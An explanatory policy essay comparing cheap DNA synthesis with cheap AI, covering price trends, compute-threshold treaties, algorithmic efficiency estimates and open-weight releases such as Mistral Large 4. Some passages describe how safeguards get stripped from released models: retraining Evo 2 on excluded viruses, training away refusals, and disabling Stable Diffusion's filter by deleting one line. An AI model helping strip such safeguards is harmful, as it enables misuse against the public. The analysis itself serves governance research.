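# Where the comparison between cheap biotechnology and cheap AI breaks down for AI governance

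## What is the comparison between cheap biotechnology and cheap AI meant to show?

AI governance is the set of laws, company rules and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The field is young, and people who work in it often look for guidance to older technologies, commonly biotechnology. Over the past few decades, it has become much cheaper to make DNA and to alter the genes of living cells. This has helped medicine and research, but it has also made it possible for more people to make dangerous viruses. Biosecurity is the set of rules, checks and preparations meant to keep people from starting an outbreak, by accident or on purpose, and to limit the harm if one starts.

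AI gets cheaper too, in that far cheaper models can do tasks that only the most expensive model could do a few years earlier. People who compare the two fields treat biotechnology as a precedent, in which a dangerous capability became cheap and governance had to adapt. They expect AI to go the same way, but they disagree about whether that is good news.

### What became cheap in biotechnology

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. The order of the units, called the sequence, carries the instructions for building the parts of a cell or virus. A sequence written out in these letters fits in an ordinary computer file.

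DNA synthesis means making DNA of a chosen sequence from chemicals. Usually a customer sends a file of the sequence to a supplier, who makes the DNA and ships it. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* likens this service to printing. As the think tank IFP points out in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, the supplier learns from the order what the customer wants and who the customer is. Synthesis screening means checking both before making or shipping anything. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on the premises. Synthesis has become much cheaper. By IFP's figures, the genetic material of a poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002 and costs under $1,000 now.

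Buying a virus's DNA is only one step in making the virus. In 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. According to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, they ordered fragments of the viral DNA by mail from a commercial supplier, then joined the fragments in a laboratory and put them into cells. Legitimate biologists also spend most of their time on laboratory work. ChinaTalk's *US China Biorisk Cooperation Yes* notes that ordering DNA takes days, while developing a drug takes years.

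Gene editing alters an existing organism by changing the DNA of its living cells at a chosen place. The best-known tool is CRISPR-Cas9. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino found unusual repeating stretches in the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli*, which turned out to help bacteria fight off viruses. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier later pioneered using this system to edit genes. A short guide molecule leads an enzyme, Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credits the tool with making genetic engineering cheaper, faster and more precise.

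Sequencing means reading DNA, and being able to read a virus cheaply doesn't give anyone the means to make one. The price of sequencing often comes up in these discussions because it has fallen so much. Research Money's *The 21st century's greatest dilemma*, for example, uses it to explain the rise of synthetic biology.

### What becomes cheap in AI

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. To train the model, a computer repeatedly runs examples through it, measures how far the output is from what the developer wants, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes compute, meaning chips and processing time, which developers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training produces a file containing the final weights.

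Running the model is a separate and much smaller job. A computer loads the weights, takes in a question and calculates an answer. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can do this without permission. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers and users reach the model over the internet, so the provider can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and after that the developer can't cut off their use.

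Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further. Evo 2, an open model from the Arc Institute, was trained on the genomes of roughly 128,000 organisms. Its developers left out of the training data every virus that infects animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the model performs very badly when asked for a virus that infects humans. In *Which Future?*, Michael Nielsen (2026) thinks it nearly certain that a user could undo this by training the model further on the missing viruses. According to CSIS, users could already do this with the first Evo model.

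### The argument in four steps

People seldom write the comparison out in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. A dangerous capability gets cheaper.
2. As it gets cheaper, more people can reach it.
3. As more people can reach it, access control weakens. (Access control means limiting who may hold a dangerous material, tool, model or piece of knowledge.)
4. Once access control weakens, governance must change.

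In an interview quoted by David Thorstad (2023) in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher Toby Ord says that the pool of people who might include someone bent on killing everyone grows thousands or millions of times larger as biotechnology spreads. CSIS gives a less dramatic history that points the same way. The American bioweapons programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people, while Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to use anthrax and botulinum in the 1990s, had fewer than two dozen technical members. But the cult's biological attacks failed, and the two people who rebuilt horsepox were scientists. Price is only one barrier, and Transformer identifies expertise as the main one this century, so the inference from lower prices to wider access is weaker than it looks.

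For AI, the argument depends on what gets cheaper. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes the frontier, the best ability available at the time, from a fixed capability, a set level of ability such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. The frontier keeps getting more expensive, while a fixed capability gets cheaper. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Anyone trying to stop terrorists from misusing AI has to worry about fixed capabilities.

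To explain why access control then weakens, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, governments could monitor large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

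Nuclear weapons have not followed this path in practice, and their history shows where the argument can fail. After the American weapons designer Ted Taylor wrote that a very simple bomb was possible, at least two people worked out plausible do-it-yourself designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. Nielsen's explanation is that a small group of countries still controls fissile material fairly well. So one ingredient of a capability can become easy to obtain while access to the capability remains controlled, provided there is a chokepoint, a step that almost every user must pass through and that few suppliers control.

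### Two conclusions from the same premises

The pessimistic conclusion is that no settlement on AI can last, because the capability keeps getting cheaper. Suppose governments find that training a model with some dangerous skill takes at least a certain amount of compute, and they agree to license every training run above that threshold. As methods improve, the skill takes less compute, and developers can eventually reach it below the threshold. Governments can lower the threshold, but then they have more developers to watch, and they must keep lowering it.

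Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar come close to this view in *The Coming Wave*, excerpted by Porchlight Books (2024). They hold that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads, and that containing AI and synthetic biology appears to be impossible. They apply a general law to both technologies rather than arguing from one to the other. Because the law covers only "almost" every foundational technology, a reader could accept that it holds for biotechnology and still ask whether it holds for AI.

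Nielsen's pessimism in *ASI existential risk* (2025) rests more on the speed of discovery than on falling prices. He is concerned with artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task. He expects that dealing with problems as they arise will work well in the short term, but finds this strategy much harder to defend over the medium term because it relies on capabilities improving slowly enough for institutions to keep up. His argument draws on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, that there may be some cheap, easily made technology that could end civilisation. Faster science would find such a technology sooner, and falling prices make the problem worse.

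The optimistic conclusion is that AI governance can rely on screening and defence, as biosecurity does. Defence here means measures that reduce the harm once others have the capability, such as vaccines or software patches. Nielsen presents this conclusion on behalf of the sceptics, as their best reply to his scenario of a cultist who asks an AI for a lethal virus. They would reply that people will control the synthesis equipment, screen the sequences, and rely on police, intelligence agencies and other institutions, with help from AI.

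Toner is the clearest advocate of a similar approach for AI. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, and wants governments and companies to use that time to prepare. For biology, her suggestions include DNA synthesis screening, broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiles of protective equipment. For computer security, they include training the operators of critical infrastructure and using the best models to build new defensive tools before attackers get equivalent models. She describes these as a sketch by a non-expert. She is more optimistic about the method than about its odds of success, and says that the buffer may prove too short and that her argument doesn't cover the risk of AI systems themselves escaping human control.

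Toner accepts most of what the pessimists say. She agrees that nobody can keep a fixed capability locked up permanently, and she favours delaying its spread only to gain time. The pessimistic and hopeful conclusions could even both be true, if an agreement on access fails but defence succeeds. The two sides disagree about whether anything can replace access control when it fails. Falling prices don't settle that question, because the pessimistic conclusion also requires that no defence will be good enough or arrive soon enough, while the hopeful one requires that screening and defence have worked in biology and that AI offers something to screen and some way to defend.

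Much writing that discusses AI and biotechnology together makes neither argument. CSIS, for example, calls for safeguards on AI models and tighter oversight of DNA synthesis because AI could help someone make a pathogen. That claim is about AI's effect on biotechnology, and it could be correct even if biotechnology were useless as a precedent for AI.

### Manheim's objection and the reply

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), the policy researcher David Manheim argues that the differences between the two risks outweigh the similarities. He says AI can hurt people in far more ways than a pathogen can, and he contrasts the institutions that deal with each risk. Countries have banned biological weapons by treaty, decades of effort have cut the rate of laboratory accidents, and there are mandatory standards for reporting disease to well-known bodies. For AI, he saw in 2024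 no international ban on dangerous development, no agreement on what counts as a reportable incident, and nobody to report one to.

In the comments, a reader going by Steve objected to adding up similarities and subtracting differences. He said there was no answer to whether he and David were more alike than different. They are nearly identical in a conversation about anatomy across the animal kingdom, but may have little in common in one about films. He argued that one can't tell whether a difference between two things invalidates the point of an analogy without knowing what that point is.

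Manheim agreed that careful people can reason this way, but complained that most people don't. He accepted narrow comparisons, such as the lesson from COVID-19 that exponential growth calls for early action, but strongly opposed sweeping ones, such as the claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. He also offered to soften his title to "Often an Unhelpful Analogy". The post had already granted that the differences alone are no reason to reject parallel approaches in the two fields.

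Steve's reply offers the better test, which is that a difference between biotechnology and AI matters only if it invalidates the particular inference someone is drawing. Much of Manheim's list fails this test. For example, the lack of an organization to receive AI incident reports is a real difference, but a government could set one up, and the biological example is a reason to do so. Manheim's complaint about loose talk is still fair, so people making the comparison need to write out their premises before anyone can apply the test.

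The same difference between biotechnology and AI can also undermine one conclusion and leave the other intact. Suppose that DNA has to come from a supplier each time, while people can share a downloaded model without one. That would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to screen AI users as suppliers screen DNA customers, but it would not reassure a pessimist.

A conclusion can still be true when the inference behind it fails. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes verifying and monitoring the users of biological AI tools, modeled on the checks that banks run against money laundering. If DNA screening turns out to be a poor guide to AI, this proposal will have to be judged on other grounds.

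### Which parts correspond

People who argue from biotechnology to AI match parts of one technology to parts of the other, often implicitly. A sequence file corresponds to a set of weights, since both are information that is easy to copy. The synthesizer that makes a molecule from the file corresponds to the chips that make a working model from the weights. Laboratory work corresponds to deployment, which means putting the running model to use, for example by offering it to customers or letting it act through software tools as an agent.

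The comparison is loose because training an AI model has no obvious counterpart in biotechnology. The closest is the research that first established a genetic sequence and what it does. The comparison is also loose because developers need chips both to train a model and to run it.

| Role | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information that stores the capability | Sequence file | Model weights |
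| Equipment that makes the information usable | DNA synthesizer | Chips |
| Work that produces an effect in the world | Laboratory work | Deployment |

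## Did the costs fall in the same way?

Both technologies have become cheaper, but at very different speeds. The price of making DNA fell steeply until about ten years ago and has changed much less since. The cost of a given AI capability still falls several-fold every year. Researchers' estimates of this yearly fall differ by more than a factor of ten, and how long an agreement to limit AI training could last depends on which estimate is right.

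### The price of DNA

Most people who quote DNA prices use figures from Rob Carlson, who began collecting them in 2000 to forecast where biotechnology was going. Figures were so scarce that he phoned people to ask how much time and effort they were spending. Others later named his graphs "Carlson curves". His table covers 1990 to 2017 and lists separate prices for reading DNA, making short strands called oligos, and making whole genes, which manufacturers assemble from oligos.

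In 1999 a synthetic gene cost $25 per base (one letter of the sequence). The price was $1 in 2006, 15 cents in 2014 and 2 cents in 2017. It fell by an average factor of about 1.5 a year over those eighteen years. Oligos fell more slowly, from 30 cents a base in 2000 to 5 cents in 2017.

Reading DNA became cheaper still. Carlson's table shows a thousandfold drop between 2014 and 2015 and no change just before or after, which looks like an error or a change of definition. The price of reading a whole human genome is a more reliable measure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, updated in August 2026, puts it at €1 million in 2007, €100,000 in 2010 and €100 to €200 now.

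The same article puts the price of writing DNA at €0.10 to €0.30 per base and describes the decline over the last decade as gradual. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) collects the prices suppliers advertise on their service pages. In August 2026 it listed Twist Bioscience at 7 cents per base pair, Quintara Biosciences at 8 cents, and Bio Basic and GenScript at 15 cents. At these prices, a gene of a thousand bases costs $70 to $150, whereas it would have cost $25,000 in 1999.

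All four prices are higher than Carlson's 2 cents for 2017. That doesn't prove prices have risen, because Carlson pieced his figures together from interviews and scattered documents, while the suppliers advertise entry prices for particular services. Still, extending the older curve to 2026 would give a price of a small fraction of a cent.

Carlson's explanation is mostly about business. A chip maker sells more transistors with each new generation of device, but a biologist who has settled on a sequence needs no more synthesis for it, because one copy of the DNA can yield billions of copies of the product. Demand for synthetic DNA grew only about as fast as the price fell, so revenue stayed roughly flat. Many suppliers sold below cost and went bankrupt. Carlson warned that prices might sometimes rise because the surviving suppliers could no longer afford losses or had fewer competitors.

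Carlson's update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025), adds that manufacturers can now assemble genes from oligos made in tiny volumes on arrays, at a claimed oligo cost of $0.00001 to $0.001 per base. If that's right, oligos have become far cheaper than finished genes. The update also states that nobody has released a new synthesis instrument, or any relevant performance figures, since 2008. The claim about instruments is wrong as written, because several companies now sell benchtop synthesizers, including DNA Script, whose Syntax machine costs about $200,000 according to the Centre for Future Generations. Carlson had allowed in an earlier post that "new boxes" might be on sale, but he lacked data on how much DNA they make, so his productivity curve leaves them out.

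Benchtop synthesizers don't change the price history either. For $200,000, a laboratory could order between 1.3 and 2.9 million base pairs of DNA at the advertised prices. Laboratories that buy a synthesizer are mainly paying to avoid waiting for orders.

### Why AI prices are harder to measure

Carlson could follow a single price because a base of DNA is the same product every year, whereas AI models change every few months. AI providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026. But the models on sale in 2026 are much better than those of 2023, so the drop in price understates how much cheaper a given ability has become.

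It also hides rising costs at the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best-performing model of the day on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price per token fell. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users pay for all of it. In the paper's example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much of it, the better score costs ten times more. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3, one of its reasoning models, at a high setting on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI.

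Toner argues that because frontier AI is getting more expensive to train, controls on advanced chips can reduce the number of actors able to build the enormous clusters it requires, even though they can't stop anyone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

Some estimates of how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper track the cost of running a trained model with that capability, and others track the compute needed to train one.

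### What a given level of ability costs to run

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tracks the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says in summary that this price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Depending on the score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

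Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They calculated the price of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the token prices in archived web pages. They then discarded every model that was both more expensive and lower-scoring than an earlier one, and estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell. It fell by a factor of about 5 a year on difficult science questions and about 12 on competition mathematics. They had only 13 data points for a test of software repairs, and the margin of error for that estimate includes no fall at all.

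Gundlach and colleagues offer three reasons why they found a slower fall in prices than Epoch did. Epoch measured the price per token, and a reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive because it uses so many. Epoch's data also began earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. Finally, Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. In both studies, the rate depends heavily on the level of ability. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of achieving the best science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7.

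Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures prices across the whole market and finds a much slower decline. Zhu combined thousands of benchmark scores into one scale of capability and used a regression to compare the prices of equally capable models from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, with an interval of 10% to 59%. New models accounted for the entire decline, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. The price at constant capability didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

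A bad actor cares about the cheapest model that is good enough, rather than the average one. Zhu also measured how fast the lowest price fell, and found a factor of about 1.6 a year among models above the January 2025 median and about 2.3 among models above the top-quarter mark. Those figures are far below Epoch's, even though they measure something similar, so the difference in method can't be the whole explanation. The period and the choice of threshold probably matter too.

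Users ultimately pay for completed tasks. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result on the price per task, but the revised version withdraws it. All twelve intervals now include zero, so the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. The result is weak because Zhu had only one set of measurements of how many tokens each model needs per task, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. Epoch researchers have estimated that the cost of completing tasks at a given level has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data can't confirm or refute that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models used for its cost frontier.

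### How much compute a given ability takes to train

An agreement that limits training depends on a different number, the compute needed to produce the ability in the first place. An early paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), tracked how much compute developers needed to match the image-recognition performance of AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, the standard estimate became 3 times a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023.

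*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) updates this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. No single benchmark lasts long enough to compare models over many years, because the early ones become too easy. The paper therefore gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as C minus D grows, passing 50% when the two are equal. Since many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C and D that best fit all the scores.

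They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family shares one training recipe, so differences within it come mainly from compute. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. When b rises by that amount, ln(F) must fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, to keep C constant. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly 6, each year.

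Small changes in k change that answer a lot because k is in an exponent. The newest Llama family has a k of 0.12, which gives a rate of about 20 times a year, while the other two give 4 or 5. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50. Their central rate was faster, at 9 times a year, when they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate. For each level of capability, its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gives the rate of progress. The median slope across levels corresponds to a 16-fold fall in the compute required each year. A weighted average gives a 60-fold fall, but the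 author chose the weights subjectively. The author forecasts a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

MIRI's approach fits the problem of misuse fairly well because it tracks how cheaply others can match an existing ability, but it is very sensitive to odd data points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of this research, notes that many of the trend lines are fitted to only a handful of models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. Published estimates for the first stage of training range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and one critic has argued that the older figure of 3 could be far too high because it treats every company's methods as equally good. The review gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and admits that this answer might change from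 day to day.

### A training limit after three years

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. As a precaution, governments ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of that amount. The table shows what happens at four of the rates above. It also shows how long the training would take on a single chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a round figure for a powerful chip. Today it would take about 3,200 years.

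| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years | Time on one chip | Months until the capability fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 117 years | 25 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² FLOP | 15 years | 15 |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 9 months | 10 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 5 days | 7 |

If the computing power needed to train the model falls by a factor of 3 each year, the ban holds for about two years. After three years, a developer would need about 117 chips for a year, a large enough purchase that an inspector might notice it. Governments could keep lowering the limit for a while. If the factor is 6, fifteen chips would be enough after three years, and inspectors would have to check ordinary university departments. At 16, one person with one chip could train the model in under a year, and at 60 it would take less than a week. No limit on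 the size of a training run can work for long at such rates unless governments monitor almost every powerful chip in the world.

If Toner's imaginary bomb needed 100 kilograms of uranium today, then after three years it would need 3.7 kilograms at the slowest rate of decline and less than half a gram at the fastest. A regime built to guard 100 kilograms might, with difficulty, guard 3.7 kilograms, but it could not guard half a gram.

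Governments could instead set a very low limit from the start. In the example, a limit of 10²² FLOP would last a little over six years if the FLOP needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, but only 20 months if it fell by a factor of 60. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring must either expand over time or begin large. It adds that chips deliver about 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year, so the cost of reaching a given capability falls even faster than the FLOP needed.

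Starting controls early catches more harmless work. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found that several ordinary jobs, including spam filtering and predicting protein structures, all needed more compute than AI-assisted scams and disinformation campaigns. This shows that once controls cover small amounts of compute, the amount used is no longer enough to separate dangerous users from everyone else. It doesn't show where to set a limit on training, because the comparison is mostly about using small models.

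A ban meant to hold back new capabilities, rather than contain an existing one, would only partly work. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise capability by around 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant, while frontier models have recently gained about 0.55 units a year. (The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about 0.56.) At those rates, progress would continue at more than half its recent speed even if training runs stopped growing.

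None of this has a close parallel in DNA synthesis. Its cost fell by an average of 1.5 times a year in Carlson's table. At that rate a tenfold fall takes nearly six years, and the pace seems to have been slower since 2017. A government could revise its rules on synthesis once a decade without their becoming badly out of date. Biotechnology is therefore a good precedent for the direction of AI costs, but anyone who also used it to predict their pace would expect an agreement on compute to last much longer than it probably would.

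### Why the fastest rates may not last

It's hard to believe that an improvement of 60 times a year could continue for long. After ten years, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 17 million, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. Even 10 times a year looks strange over several years. Epoch AI points out in its review that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency at that rate, even though their designs aren't very different.

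Part of the answer may be that some improvements bring their full benefit only at large scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the pattern continues, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions comes from companies applying a couple of old ones to ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise credits the transformer with gains of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and finds that some other improvements do little for small models or even make them worse.

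If the best improvements need scale, people working below a training limit would gain less from them than the historical rates suggest, and the limit would last longer than the table implies. But the experiment went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the result for runs about a hundred thousand times larger is an extrapolation, so it would be risky to base a treaty on it.

Better data explains another part of the fall in costs. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and increasingly to text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A one-time switch to better data can make costs fall very steeply for a year or two, but it is unclear how much of that can be repeated.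 Distillation also requires a capable teacher to exist first, so it lowers the cost of copying existing abilities more than the cost of developing new ones.

Finally, developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes its scores improve faster than the abilities people care about. Epoch AI thinks this warrants only slight scepticism, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

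For these reasons, 60 looks like a poor number to plan around. But even the lower rates are a problem for a fixed limit. If the true figure is 6, the cautious ban in the example still fails in 15 months.

### Can AI make itself cheaper?

AI prices are also falling partly because a better model can reduce the cost of making the next one. AI research consists largely of writing software, preparing data and running experiments, and AI models can help with all three. DNA production has only a weak version of this feedback. Companies now build DNA with specially engineered enzymes, and engineers use synthetic DNA to develop enzymes, but the DNA doesn't do any of the research. Judging by Carlson's account of the industry, cheap DNA may even have slowed further improvement by leaving suppliers with so little money.

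It is unclear whether AI's contribution to its own progress is a modest help or an accelerating loop. Economists of AI usually express this as the return to software research, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does the research and the return is above one, each round of improvement adds enough AI labour to make the next round come sooner. If the return is below one, each round takes longer than the last and progress slows.

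According to Epoch AI's review, estimates of the return fall on both sides of one. Some are based on software improving only threefold a year. If higher estimates of that rate are right, the return is also higher and an accelerating loop is more likely. The review also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that software can improve without ever larger training runs.

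The main argument against a strong loop is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If the important improvements only appear at large scale, even a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same computers. The review calls this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and says automated researchers might find ways around the bottleneck. Zhu's flat price index for the first half of 2026 is also weak evidence against a strong loop, because it measures what companies charge, and a company whose costs have fallen can keep the savings as profit.

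Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. The first reasoning models appeared shortly afterwards, and they are a simpler explanation than AI doing its own research. The detection method also finds an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that contains none. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what would follow if a company could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation, which the paper calls speculative, is useful for working out what a strong feedback loop would look like, but it can't show whether one has started.

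A weak loop is enough to make AI different from DNA, because it can keep prices falling without relying on growing demand or one clever invention. A strong loop would do more damage to an agreement. Prices would then fall at least as fast as the rates in the table, and they would fall fastest when the models, and whatever governments were trying to keep out of reach, had become most capable.

### What the price of one input leaves out

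All these figures describe the price of an ingredient, which in biology may be a small part of the total cost. If making a pathogen costs $100,000, of which DNA accounts for $1,000, then free DNA would make the project only 1% cheaper. The larger costs are laboratory work and the skill to do it, and those don't appear on a Carlson curve. The steep decline in DNA prices was therefore less alarming than it looked, and its slowing over the last decade is not very comforting.

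Training compute is an incomplete measure too. The estimates cover the run that produced a model and mostly leave out failed attempts, smaller experiments and staff. They also leave out much of the cost of data. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on it. To match the result of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run with a thousandth of the compute, someone has to know which methods and data made that possible. If companies keep those secret, the capability may stay out of an amateur's reach for some time after the table shows it fitting on a few chips.

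For some digital crimes, the cost of computing may be close to the whole cost. Puri simulated phishing, voice cloning, disinformation and similar campaigns, basing their size on historical cases, and found that ten older data-centre chips would supply more computing power than even the upper estimates of what the campaigns required. Such a cluster costs a few thousand dollars second-hand. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that small models are good enough to carry out every campaign, but found that the model size needed to reach one benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year.

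Those crimes are serious but not catastrophic, and achieving a benchmark score is very different from causing either kind of harm. The price evidence therefore supports only the limited claim that the cost of compute is weakening as a barrier to AI misuse much faster than the cost of DNA ever did as a barrier to biological misuse. How much that matters depends on the other barriers and on whether an attacker needs to train a model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, and anyone who downloads an open model pays none of the cost of training it.

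## What difference does it make that AI models can be copied and DNA has to be made?

Anyone can download an open model for little more than the price of an internet connection. Making another copy of the weights file takes only some disk space, and the developer may never know about it. A DNA supplier, however, has to use more chemicals and machine time whenever a laboratory orders a gene, even one it has ordered before, and each order gives the supplier a chance to check what the customer is buying.

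An extra copy of a model costs almost nothing and needs no supplier, while each order of DNA costs money and needs one. But living things copy themselves, so the need for a DNA supplier is less of a safeguard than it seems. AI also still has a physical input that governments might control, because a model's weights are useless without chips to run them.

### The arithmetic of a copy

Mistral Large 4, the largest model from the French company Mistral, is a convenient example. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported on 29 October 2026 that the company had put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives the model's size as about 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. In the official version each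 parameter takes up one byte, so the file is about 1.05 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, the download takes

1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,400 seconds,

or 2 hours and 20 minutes. Engineers can shrink the file by rounding the numbers so that each takes fewer bits.

| Version | Size | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Hardware that can run it |
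|---|---|---|---|
| One byte (8 bits) per parameter | 1.05 TB | 2 hours 20 minutes | Eight data-centre chips |
| Mostly 4 bits | 610 GB | 1 hour 21 minutes | Four data-centre chips |
| About 2 bits | 298 GB | 40 minutes | One Apple computer with 512 GB of memory |

The hardware has to hold the whole model in fast memory. Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for any one piece of text, but which ones it uses changes each time, so all its parameters must be loaded. An Nvidia B200, a current data-centre chip, has about 180 gigabytes of memory. Six could just hold the full version, with little room left for the calculation, and the examples on Mistral's model card all use eight, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral asks for four B200s or the newer B300s to run the 4-bit version.

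Hugging Face's staff got the model running on a single Apple computer at about 15 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Only the heavily compressed versions fit on that machine, and Lautier notes in *Mistral Large 4* that nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the compression destroys. If the computer ran all day, it would produce about 1.3 million tokens, which Mistral sells through its hosted service for less than $3. Few people would buy such a machine to save money. They would buy it to keep their questions private from a provider.

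Even very large models can be downloaded in hours. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second.

### A release is permanent

Mistral released its model in two stages. From 6 October people could use a preview on the company's servers, and ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. Until the weights came out on 29 October, Mistral could have fixed a fault for every user at once or withdrawn the model. After that it could still publish a corrected version, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using the original.

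Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. Mistral says the released model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. But news.at reports that the company also concedes the model could make real attacks easier. The refusals come from training, which a user with the weights can try to undo. Some models' safeguards take even less effort to remove. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) notes that a user could disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code.

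A licence helps only a little. Mistral's licence requires companies to get permission before they sell access to the model as a service. Mistral can enforce that against a cloud provider it can identify and sue, but anonymous users are harder to hold to a licence.

DeepNude, an app that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nude images, shows how little withdrawing an app can achieve. Its maker took it down in 2019, within days of the first press coverage, but Puri notes that clones of its model still exist and contribute to sexual extortion.

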